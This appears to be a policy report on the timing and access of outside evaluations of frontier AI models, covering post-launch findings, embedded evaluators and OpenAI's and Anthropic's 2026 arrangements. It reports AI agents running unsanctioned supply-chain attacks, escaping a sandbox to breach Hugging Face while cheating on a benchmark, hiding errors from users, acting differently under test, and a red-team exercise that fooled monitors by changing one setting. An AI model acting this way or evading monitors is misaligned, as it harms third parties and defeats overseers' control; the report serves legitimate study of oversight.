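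The count is consistent with that narrower claim but doesn't prove it. Rewording a system card doesn't count as a response, so the 154 findings include any that changed only the wording. They also include problems that companies fixed without saying so and findings that came too late to affect the launch, and the published totals don't separate these groups. The claim may even be too favorable to companies, because it depends on outside findings getting into the system card. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations that developers cited in 75 system cards and found that 68% were internal. That leaves about 166, or slightly more than two per card.

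Companies could make such counts much easier to interpret. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests that a developer publish which of an evaluator's recommendations it will adopt, who is responsible for each, and by when, and then report on its progress. OpenAI has already done part of this. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, it trained a copy to be as dangerous as possible to estimate what a malicious user could achieve. Outside reviewers spent several weeks examining the method, and OpenAI says their advice changed the final version. The company recorded which suggestions it had adopted and why it rejected the rest. The advice changed the test rather than the model, but it reached OpenAI before the release, which matters more than usual because gpt-oss can't be recalled once people have downloaded it.

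## Findings that arrive after release

Evaluators often publish results weeks or months after customers have started using a model. In some cases testing began only after launch, and in others the company had the results before the public did. Evaluators also go back to models already in use and run new tests. The table shows the number of days from a model's first availability outside the company to the publication of results.

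| Model | Evaluator | Launch | Results published | Gap in days | Did the developer have the result before launch? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | METR | 13 May 2024 | 7 August 2024 | 86 | Unknown |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (original) | METR | 20 June 2024 | 30 October 2024 | 132 | Unknown |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | UK and US institutes | 22 October 2024 | 19 November 2024 | 28 | Probably |
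| o1 | UK and US institutes | 5 December 2024 | 18 December 2024 | 13 | Probably |
| DeepSeek-R1 | METR | 20 January 2025 | 5 March 2025 | 44 | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | UK institute | 25 March 2025 | No separate report | – | No |
| Grok 4 | METR | By 10 July 2025 | By the end of August 2025 | At most about 52 | Probably not |
| Claude Mythos Preview | METR | 7 April 2026, to selected organisations | 8 May 2026 | 31 | Probably |
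| GPT-6 Astra | UK institute | 3 September 2026 | 28 September 2026 | 25 | Yes, at least the first results |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | UK institute | Mid-November 2026 | 1 December 2026 | About 14 | Probably |

The two oldest reports, on GPT-4o and the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, have the longest gaps between release and publication. METR lists both as partnerships with the developer but gives only their publication dates. OpenAI published GPT-4o's system card the day after METR's report, so it had probably seen METR's results before the public did, though not necessarily before the launch in May. Anthropic replaced the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet with an upgraded version eight days before METR published its report.

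### Tests that begin after launch

METR tested DeepSeek-R1 without the company's involvement, and it probably tested Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, in the same way. Future Timeline's *Grok 4 brings ARC-AGI breakthrough closer* (2025) describes the model as just announced on 10 July 2025, and METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025) lists it among the models METR had evaluated. The 52 days in the table are counted from that date to the end of August, on the assumption that METR had finished by then. METR names xAI among the companies that have given it access, but it lists no evaluation report on Grok 4, so there is no label showing whether xAI took part.

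Gemini 2.5 Pro is better documented, mainly because people complained about it. According to *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, by the campaign group PauseAI, Google made the model available free to anyone on 25 March 2025. On 3 April, a Google manager explained that the company had not published a model card (its name for a system card) because the release was "experimental". Google told Fortune on 9 April that it had tested the model before release, but it did not answer questions about the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). It published the model card on 16 April, 22 days after the launch.

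Google DeepMind later told Time magazine that it had shared Gemini 2.5 with AISI only after the March release, so nothing AISI found could have affected the launch. On 29 August, 157 days after the launch, a spokesperson said that the model, like the company's others, had undergone safety checks by AISI and other outside testers (Fortune, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust*, 2025). That is true whether AISI tested the model before or after release, but the statement began "As part of our development process", which most readers would take to mean before release.

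Evaluators cause some of the delay themselves. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that, because its capacity is limited, it may measure a model some time after its release, or not at all.

### Tests run before launch and published later

AISI's staff normally tell companies what they have found before they tell the public. One of its computer scientists says in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) that the companies then try to fix the problem and report back. A finding published after a launch may therefore have reached the company in time to affect the release.

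METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and added the model to its public chart on 8 May, between 38 and 68 days later. It estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours, the point beyond which it considers its current tasks unreliable. METR needed access from Anthropic to test the model in March, so Anthropic probably knew the result before it opened the model to selected organisations on 7 April, though neither has published when METR shared it. In those months METR was also carrying out company-wide risk assessments, which aren't timed to launches. Few customers could use Mythos Preview in April, so the delay in publishing mattered less to them than to governments and security teams trying to judge what was coming.

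AISI's work on GPT-6 Astra shows most clearly how a finding can reach the company early but everyone else late. The institute had seen AI agents attack real software projects unasked during hacking evaluations, and it designed a test to see whether Astra would do something similar. It gave the model a difficult hacking exercise in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Other language models simulated the computers and websites, so Astra could not reach anything real. AISI explains in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) that it switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, the filters that would normally block such activity, to see what the model would attempt without them.

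Astra carried out a complete attack on a target outside the exercise in 29.2% of runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did in a smaller set of tests. AISI then made the instructions more explicit and repeated the ten scenarios most likely to provoke the behaviour. Complete attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49, according to Constantin's *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (2026). AISI's main reservation is that Astra may have noticed the simulation and acted differently because of it. A model that attacks only targets it correctly believes to be fake is much less worrying than these rates suggest. In earlier incidents, though, other companies' models had wrongly concluded that real systems were simulated.

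AISI published these rates 25 days after the rollout began, but OpenAI had included a summary of the institute's findings in the system card on launch day. In that summary, Astra showed the behaviour in 60 of 499 runs (12%), and in 2 of 500 when the instructions explicitly ruled out using the internet. AISI was still running follow-up experiments at the time. The summary doesn't explain how its 12% relates to the later 29.2%. The two figures may come from different scenarios or different ways of counting, so it is unclear whether OpenAI knew the higher figure at launch.

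The summary also gave no rate for GPT-5.6 Sol, which mattered because OpenAI was presenting Astra as better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. Its evidence included a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks in which Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73. Both comparisons could be right, since OpenAI replayed ordinary work and AISI set a frustrating hacking problem. But a security firm choosing between the two models would have cared more about AISI's comparison, and would have had to wait 25 days for it. The security company Socket cautioned in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that OpenAI's results show better behaviour in the settings it tested but don't establish that Astra will stay within scope everywhere.

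A publication gap can also be deliberate. In software security, a researcher who finds a flaw usually tells the manufacturer first and publishes only after the manufacturer has had time to fix it. AISI has explored adapting this practice to AI safeguards. Publishing a working jailbreak on launch day would help attackers, so waiting a few weeks is reasonable if the company uses the time to make a fix. The case for waiting is much weaker for a comparison of how often two models exceed their instructions, because it gives attackers little they could use.

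### New tests of a model already in use

AISI tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its launch and included it again in a routine hacking evaluation that began on 25 July 2026, 16 days after general release. OpenAI says AISI told it on 3 August that models from OpenAI and another company had gone beyond the scope of the test. That was nine days after testing began and 25 days after general release. Two of the 19 events involved GPT-5.6 Sol. Dates this exact are rare for findings delivered before a launch. Both organisations had reason to publish them because each was accounting for a security incident.

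Evaluators also build new tests after a model comes out. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in, and expected no model released in 2026 to break in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. A typical run took about 15 hours and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed, and GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in none.

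AISI published all three results together on 1 December, in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). That was about two weeks after GPT-6.2's release, 89 days after GPT-6's and 145 days after GPT-5.6 Sol's general release. The gaps are longer for the two older models because AISI included them as a baseline, which let readers see how quickly hacking ability had grown in a few months.

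### What can still change after launch

Safeguards are usually the easiest to change, because the developer runs the model on its own servers and can adjust a filter without involving customers. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI extended its internal monitoring for misaligned behaviour to all customer use where the model operates tools. If an evaluator reports a new kind of misbehaviour, OpenAI can set the monitor to detect it. AISI warned that monitoring and isolation from other systems may become less reliable as models improve, and in OpenAI's own tests, Astra could sometimes evade its monitors when told to.

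Companies can also widen access in steps. OpenAI said it planned to give Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a group of testers first and to other defenders afterwards, through a programme called Daybreak Blue. A finding that arrives between the two steps can delay the wider access, though a delay does little about the problem AISI found, in which the model itself exceeded its instructions.

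A company can also withdraw a model after release. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it made the model excessively flattering. The company could return customers to the previous version, which they already knew. Withdrawal would have been harder to justify for GPT-6 Astra, even after AISI's report. If the simulations reflected real use, returning customers to GPT-5.6 Sol would have reduced unauthorised attacks. But OpenAI's automated attempts to hijack the models with hidden instructions succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol and only 0.21% against Astra. Withdrawal would therefore have increased the risk of hijacking, and much of the burden would have fallen on customers who had already built products on Astra.

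If a company doesn't want to withdraw a model, findings that arrive after its release can still affect the next one. About seven weeks passed between AISI's September report and the release of GPT-6.2 Astra, long enough to rerun the same scenarios on the new model. On the day AISI published, OpenAI announced that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a decision it based on its own tests. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* discusses the two together, but the shared date is not evidence that AISI influenced the decision.

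Customers can act on an evaluator's findings without the developer. AISI found that clearer instructions greatly reduced Astra's attacks, so anyone who gives the model a security task can easily list the permitted systems and rule out all others. A cautious customer would also cut off internet access, because Astra sometimes exceeded even explicit limits. OpenAI's launch-day summary contained enough to suggest both precautions to customers who read that part of the system card.

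Governments can also respond to late findings. AISI shared its December results with the British prime minister before publishing them, according to the Turkish news report *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre used the results to urge organisations to take services offline if they don't need the internet and to fix flaws within hours, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. The centre admitted that this advice wasn't new but said that following it had become more urgent. These measures protect against every model with similar abilities, whichever company built it, so they remain worthwhile even when a finding comes too late to affect the launch.

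### Models with released weights

Most of these options depend on the developer keeping control of the model. When a company publishes the weights, anyone can download them and run the model on their own computers. The company can't add a filter to those copies, monitor how people use them or restrict them to vetted users. It can remove the files from its website, but people who have downloaded them keep a working model. Users can also train the model further to undo its refusals. A company that learns of a dangerous ability the day after such a release can issue a warning, publish a safer version that nobody has to adopt, or ask hosting services to stop offering the old one.

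The developer therefore has to build in any lasting protection before release. One method is to leave dangerous material out of the training data so the model never learns it. AISI reported in October 2026 that this worked well for open-weight protein models, but that the protection might not survive further training. Even this safeguard depends on thorough testing before release.

Outside tests of open models have tended to come after release, as METR's tests of DeepSeek's models did. A joint assessment by the UK and US institutes, published in July 2026, found that Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, trailed the leading closed American models in hacking ability.

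Findings about a closed model that arrive after its release can still help defenders prepare for open models with similar abilities. AISI estimated in July 2026 that recent open models matched the hacking abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that lag holds, open models would reach the abilities AISI measured in GPT-6 Astra between January and April 2027, and AISI's December report would give defenders one to four months to prepare. The lag was six to ten months for most of 2025 and may still be shrinking, so defenders should not count on the later date.

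### Whether later testing is better

Testing after launch lets an evaluator study the product customers use, instead of a checkpoint that may change before release, and take as long as it needs. An evaluator that uses only public access also has no confidentiality terms limiting what it publishes. Apollo Research's work on GPT-6 Astra shows how testing before launch can fall short. Apollo had three days with a near-final version, two of them with a fast connection and a view of the model's reasoning. In one scenario Astra falsified data in only 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra mentioned being tested in 41 to 51% of Apollo's samples, depending on the reasoning setting. Apollo concluded that, given this awareness and the short window, the low rates were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment. A longer test after launch might have settled the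 question, particularly if Apollo could have based its scenarios on real customer requests.

The other advantage of testing after release is that evaluators can draw on evidence of how models behave in use. AISI could design its supply-chain test because agents had already misbehaved in similar ways, and it considers information about past incidents valuable for assessing new models. It also acknowledges that a test modelled on old failures may not reveal new kinds.

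But evaluators with only public access normally can't switch off the classifiers, as AISI did with Astra, or read the model's full reasoning. If the safeguards block every dangerous request, an evaluator learns that they work but not what the model would do if somebody got past them. The evaluator could ask the company for deeper access after launch, but the company would probably impose confidentiality terms again.

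The main objection is that harm can start on the first day. Suppose customers give a model a million tasks a day and it does something seriously wrong in one of every 10,000. That would be 100 incidents a day, or 2,500 over 25 days, the time between GPT-6 Astra's launch and AISI's full report. The company could have prevented all of them if it had learned of the problem before launch, but by the 25th day it could prevent only later incidents. If the harm is a single catastrophe, such as a successful biological attack, a fix on the 25th day may come too late.

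Commercial commitments also make a company less likely to respond to late findings. A company that delays a launch gives up sales it hopes to make, but after launch it has signed contracts, customers have built the model into their products, and withdrawal would mean admitting that the launch was a mistake. The Belfer Center's count can't show how much difference this makes. However, bad publicity after launch puts pressure on a company that a confidential warning does not.

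Whether to test before or after release depends mostly on whether the company could reverse the harm. Evaluators should test before launch for abilities that could contribute to mass casualties, for a tendency to attack systems without permission, and for anything dangerous in a model whose weights the company will publish. If internal use is itself a risk, even findings that arrive by launch day are too late. Later testing is better for findings that need many users or long observation, such as how often rare mistakes occur in ordinary work, which new jailbreaks appear once thousands of people are trying, and how several companies' models compare on the same tasks. Misbehaviour like Astra's calls for testing both before and after release. A short test before launch can detect it and lead to clearer instructions and closer monitoring. Repeating the test on the released product, with its safeguards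 on, would show whether those measures work.

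## Evaluators working inside companies during training

OpenAI's staff could use GPT-6 Astra before any customer did, so an outside test timed for the launch could do little about harm from that use. Some evaluators want to start while a company is still training its model, and in 2026 a few of them began working inside AI companies.

### Harm before a launch

In January 2025, METR argued that an AI model can endanger people before its release. Carmakers crash-test a car before they sell it because the car mainly endangers the people who use it. METR thinks testing before release suits AI if most of the danger comes from malicious customers or mass use. But a company can endanger outsiders just by possessing a powerful model or using it in-house. Thieves might steal the weights, or employees might misuse the model. Even during training, the model might pursue goals that nobody gave it, for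 example by sabotaging research, copying its own weights off the company's hardware or coercing people into helping it.

METR asked developers to forecast a model's abilities before training it, and to avoid developing models that their precautions can't handle. It also asked them to test for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use at the latest. Researchers who study dangerous pathogens must take strong security measures long before any product exists, and METR wanted the same for models that could automate AI research or help build biological weapons.

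METR wanted companies to put more effort into earlier measures because they had neglected these compared with pre-launch testing. It did not want them to drop pre-launch testing, which can still prevent harms caused by customers, such as the mass spread of knowledge about weapons of mass destruction. These harms grow with the number of people who can use a model, which jumps at launch.

Evaluators also have reason to examine training itself, because testing a finished model doesn't show how it came to behave as it does. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI found GPT-5.6 Sol, during training, began leaving instructions for its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. An evaluator with only the launch version might catch the model hiding an error, but couldn't tell when the habit began or what had encouraged it. Similarly,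 John Steidley, chief of staff at Palisade Research, argues in TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* that only training data and logs can establish whether a company trained a model to do well on a test of shutdown resistance.

Apollo Research concedes that developers know their own training runs better than any outsider. But it argues that spotting scheming takes different skills from building models and gives a company no commercial edge. One outside group could therefore develop those skills and apply them at several companies. The group could also examine secret material and publish only its conclusion. Apollo thinks this would work only if outside review of training becomes normal, because a single cooperative developer can't support the group.

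### The Hugging Face breach

Harm before launch was hypothetical until July 2026, when internal models that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandbox (the sealed environment meant to contain them) and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July. The attack began two days after the general release of GPT-5.6 Sol and ended 52 days before GPT-6 Astra began to reach customers.

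If OpenAI had given evaluators access to Astra 20 business days before launch, as the EU's Code of Practice suggests for most tests, they would have started on 6 August, 24 days after the attack ended. An earlier test of GPT-5.6 Sol might have given some warning, and METR did report in June that Sol cheated unusually often. But the breach also depended on a flaw in the sandbox and on monitoring that the agents evaded. An evaluator who can only send prompts to a model can't inspect the sandbox or the monitoring.

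According to TecnoAndroid, many researchers, including Apollo's, believe that outsiders working permanently inside OpenAI could have prevented the breach. This is plausible but hard to establish, because the outsiders would have had to recognise early signs whose significance OpenAI's own engineers had missed. Their one advantage would have been that looking for such signs was their whole job.

Earlier testing alone wouldn't have been enough, because the agents escaped during a test. Anthropic later disclosed that internal models had reached the internet during hacking evaluations and entered the production systems of three organisations. In August, news reports described a similar case at Meta. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* traces both companies' incidents to misconfigured test environments. A company that tests for dangerous abilities earlier in training also needs someone to check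 the test environment earlier.

METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the breach. They could ask staff how OpenAI had constructed the data, and they obtained a fuller set of transcripts when the first proved inadequate. But they couldn't query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. There was also so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. METR published its account on 26 August, eight days before Astra's launch, which was early enough to inform the launch only because the harm had already happened.

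### The Frontier Risk Report

METR had by then tried assessing companies on a schedule unrelated to their launches. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. They also shared non-public information about how their staff used AI, how they monitored it and how fast it was improving. The assessment ran from 16 February to 16 March 2026, and METR published the report on 19 May.

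METR asked whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but couldn't make it robust against a company determined to shut it down. METR expected this to change substantially within months. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) adds that agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their limits to finish the work or appear to finish it. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no case in which agents had done anything egregious to gain long-term power.

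The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to cheat on a hacking benchmark, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. This fits well with the description METR had published 53 days before the attack. A regular assessment that OpenAI took part in had thus produced a relevant warning between launches. OpenAI may have acted on some of what METR told it privately, but the general warning did not lead to changes that prevented the breach.

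The companies could redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves, and METR noted redactions only where it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. A company could also withdraw unannounced at any time before it approved the use of its information, so readers can't know whether a company with worse results joined and then withdrew. However, none of the four had the right to approve the final report, and they received a draft only a week before publication. METR regards this as a meaningful improvement on earlier agreements, which required it to submit certain reports for approval.

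METR considers such periodic assessments much more promising for judging misalignment than studying a single model at its public release. It has tentatively planned another round for late 2026. These assessments can inform decisions, made throughout the year, about how much freedom to give internal agents and how closely to watch them. But if a company finishes training a model just after one assessment, it may use the model internally for months before the next.

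### Researchers on site

In March 2026 a METR researcher also spent three weeks inside Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors its AI agents. Acting as a misbehaving agent, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. For example, changing one setting made the system misclassify an agent's activity, so the monitors were much less likely to check it. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, METR considered this flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

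METR also pointed out that monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had been able to read the notes and brainstorming behind the attack. Current models do their hard thinking in text that monitors can read, so METR thinks such an attack would be very difficult for them. Fixing the monitoring still protects against every later model the company uses internally, including those it hasn't begun to train.

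From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to OpenAI for a similar exercise. The researchers had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff, but OpenAI employees accompanied them on site, and they worked on company devices that never left the building. They found several ways to evade monitoring or security limits. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received the full findings but the researchers agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the researchers couldn't independently disclose what it had removed. OpenAI said it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the patches.

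### OpenAI's November agreements

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations for a first phase of embedded assessments. Depending on what each assessment needs, OpenAI offers access to some of the resources its researchers use, including checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with staff.

Apollo has the most detailed published terms. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), six of its researchers will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will assess four claims about subversion, meaning a model covertly working against its developer's intentions: that training did not encourage it, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. For the first claim, Apollo can examine selected checkpoints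 and unreleased models, training data, records of how OpenAI intervened in training, and the rewards that models received during reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards successful attempts at a task.

OpenAI may withhold material if sharing it is technically infeasible, would threaten security or would expose intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold material merely because it is unfavourable. It can also redact evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, and Apollo can then explain how the redactions limit what readers can check. Apollo can publish information it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

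METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. It can sample relevant checkpoints and read records of training, testing and monitoring. METR will choose its own priorities within the agreed run and resources. It has also reached a preliminary agreement with OpenAI to test the company's monitoring again.

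Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will help monitor and debug training runs. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will look for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI runs after post-training, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI can redact confidential information from what the four organisations publish.

### Anthropic and Accenture

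Anthropic had announced its first embedded evaluator two months earlier, in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (18 September 2026). Faculty, the AI business of the consulting company Accenture, leads the work and will try to make models misbehave, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Anthropic promises embedded evaluators access comparable to an employee's, so that they can watch models develop in training, follow the decisions that govern them and speak directly to staff.

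Anthropic's arrangement gives evaluators broader access than Apollo has at OpenAI, but it is much less specific. Anthropic acknowledged that no standards exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and it did not say which information it may withhold. Outsiders can't properly compare the two companies' arrangements until Anthropic publishes terms.

The table shows when findings from each arrangement reach the company and the public. The last column is an inference from what each evaluator studies.

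| Arrangement | Who receives the findings, and when | What they could still affect |
|---|---|---|
| METR's Frontier Risk Report | Each company first, privately; the public 64 days after the assessment ended | Freedom and monitoring of internal agents |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic; the public in METR's reports | Repairs to monitoring |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI | OpenAI, in a 61-page report; the public in a summary 72 days after the work ended | Repairs to monitoring and security limits |
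| Apollo at OpenAI | OpenAI before publication; the public in two reports, undated | Later training runs and internal use |
| METR on OpenAI's largest run | OpenAI and the public, dates not announced | The run, if it is still going; otherwise use and release of the model |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Mainly OpenAI's researchers; the public as the work progresses | Training runs in progress |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI and the public, dates not announced | The tests OpenAI relies on before a release |
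| Accenture at Anthropic | Not settled | Potentially training, internal use and release |

Goodfire's findings can influence decisions most directly, because its main audience is the OpenAI researchers who can change a training run. Apollo's results could come too late for the models it examines. If Apollo discovers that a reward encouraged deception in a finished run, OpenAI can stop using the model or train it further, but it can remove the reward only from later runs. Still, four months should give Apollo time to follow up a strange result, whereas it had only three days with a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra.

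### Safety cases before training continues

An early finding matters only if someone is making a decision at about that time. OpenAI's release process has few decisions during training itself. In September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring safety cases before frontier training runs continue. Safety cases, which are also used in industries such as nuclear power, are written arguments, supported by evidence, that an activity is safe enough under stated conditions.

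Under such a rule, the company would have to judge during a run whether the evidence still supported continuing. If the model had become better at hacking than expected, the argument that its sandbox would contain it might no longer hold, and the company would have to strengthen the sandbox or pause the run. A review shortly before launch would come too late for this, because the model would already have spent weeks or months in that sandbox.

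Suppose a training run lasts 120 days, the company reviews its safety case on days 40 and 80, and it plans to launch on day 180. On day 70, an evaluator discovers that the training rewards the model for hiding its mistakes. The company can consider this at the day-80 review, with 40 days of training left and 100 days before launch. An evaluator who receives the model 28 days before launch would get it on day 152, after the run had ended. The company would then have to repeat part of the run or try to remove the habit with more training. Pausing on day 80 would leave expensive chips idle, but the company would not yet have a launch event to cancel.

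AISI suggests testing when risk is likely to have increased. One trigger would be a model in training exceeding the previous best results on general benchmarks. This would suit safety cases better than fixed dates if a model's abilities rose suddenly, but the company would need to run those benchmarks often enough to notice the rise.

It is unclear whether outside findings would count in OpenAI's reviews. In the announcement that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI describes the embedded assessments as "complementing" its safety cases. That could mean reviewers must consider Apollo's findings, or only that the assessments exist alongside the safety cases. Apollo's four claims are the kind a safety case for training would need, so its evidence could easily go into one. But the terms that OpenAI and Apollo have described cover access, redactions and publication, and don't make continuing a training run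 depend on Apollo's view.

Outside findings could also arrive too late. If Apollo reported only at the end of its four months, OpenAI might already have completed several reviews and approved a run before learning of a reason to stop it. To prevent this, Apollo would have to report serious findings as it made them, and the people who approve the safety case would have to answer them in writing before training continued.

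### Who sets the scope

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Several researchers think the November agreements fall well short of this. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). None of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

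Three safety employees OpenAI had fired also said the company was retreating from its promise. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the two groups that investigated the Hugging Face breach, so he knew such work firsthand. He was in dispute with OpenAI, but the published restrictions support much of his criticism.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Evaluators can ask to speak to more employees, and there is a process for confirming what they learn informally. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but maintains that it doesn't meet Altman's commitment. This seems right. Apollo will see much more than it could through a connection to a model, but frightened or puzzled employees are a valuable source of early warnings, and the rules make them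 harder to reach.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends covering at least three areas: the monitoring of internal agents, the security controls on them and the alignment of the models. OpenAI's four agreements concentrate on alignment and, to a lesser extent, monitoring. None has the security of test sandboxes as its announced focus, although a sandbox flaw contributed to the July breach. The paper also recommends letting evaluators ask for any further information they need and requiring the company to give a specific reason if it refuses. Under such a rule, an evaluator who found a weak sandbox while studying alignment could ask for more information about it.

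Wider access does not guarantee useful findings, a concern behind Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). The investigators of the Hugging Face breach had more transcripts than they could read. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, told NPR that testing a whole system of interacting agents, rather than a single model, adds many sources of variation to the results. Embedded evaluators study such systems, so a specific flaw they can demonstrate, like the misclassified activity at Anthropic, is better evidence than a general judgement that a company's monitoring is good.

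### Money, secrecy and staff

On the day Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture, more than 100 AI researchers signed an open letter asking that embedded evaluators have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Accenture appears not to meet this condition, because it already runs a joint business group with Anthropic. Anthropic will also pay Accenture directly for its work. An evaluator that could lose other business has a reason to soften its findings, and perhaps to report them late.

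Anthropic says the work is too urgent to wait for a better system. It wants funding to eventually come from a common pool or from governments, and it is discussing a trial with METR, which would use its own money. But critics question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Separate funding also doesn't remove all pressure. METR acknowledged that its need for good relations with companies influenced how it designed the Frontier Risk Report and which redactions it contested. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment.

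Companies worry that an evaluator might carry trade secrets to a rival or overhear something outside the agreed scope. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* argues that working on site can be safer than remote access, which exposes credentials over the internet. Companies can issue their own devices, log activity and bar evaluators from joining a competitor for a time. Some senior American bank examiners, for instance, must wait a year before accepting paid work from a bank they have supervised. Employees can often move to a rival immediately, so a well-restricted evaluator might pose less risk than they do.

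Legal risk is harder to remove. A court could order an evaluator to hand over its records, as one ordered the bank Capital One to produce a consultant's report on a data breach. While participation is voluntary, a company can avoid this risk by keeping evaluators out. The paper accepts that companies that let them in will largely have to bear it. Those companies may gain some credibility in return, but a cautious legal department could easily decide that this isn't worth the risk.

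The shortage of evaluators affects timing most directly. Apollo's team of six, working for four months, amounts to 24 person-months. If four companies each hosted teams of six in all three recommended areas, they would need 72 full-time evaluators. According to the paper, evaluation organisations might have to take people away from tests before launch. Embedding could therefore give companies earlier findings about internal risks but later or thinner findings about misuse by customers. Standard contracts and a company liaison would save some effort. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest a billion dollars over five years, which may eventually train more people, but experienced evaluators will remain scarce for a while.

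### No power to stop a run

No announced arrangement is known to let an evaluator stop a training run or a release. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation* reports that Anthropic will keep training and releasing models while evaluators work. A company could therefore learn of a serious problem months before launch and still release the model.

Giving evaluators a veto would have drawbacks. It would make them partly responsible for the company's decisions, and Anthropic insists that the safety of its models remains its own responsibility. A small nonprofit might also hesitate to halt a training run costing many millions of dollars on uncertain evidence, and companies would probably admit fewer outside evaluators if those evaluators could halt training.

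*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* proposes making a senior employee formally accountable for responding to findings. Serious or unresolved findings would go to the board or a body such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. If those failed to deal with a particularly serious concern, it would go to a government body. The paper also proposes that evaluators work continuously and publish detailed reports at least every quarter. A quarterly report could be three months behind a fast training run, so private escalation would have to be quicker.

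Publication also puts some pressure on a company, but slowly. METR and Redwood published their summary of OpenAI's monitoring on 22 October, seven weeks after GPT-6 Astra began reaching customers.
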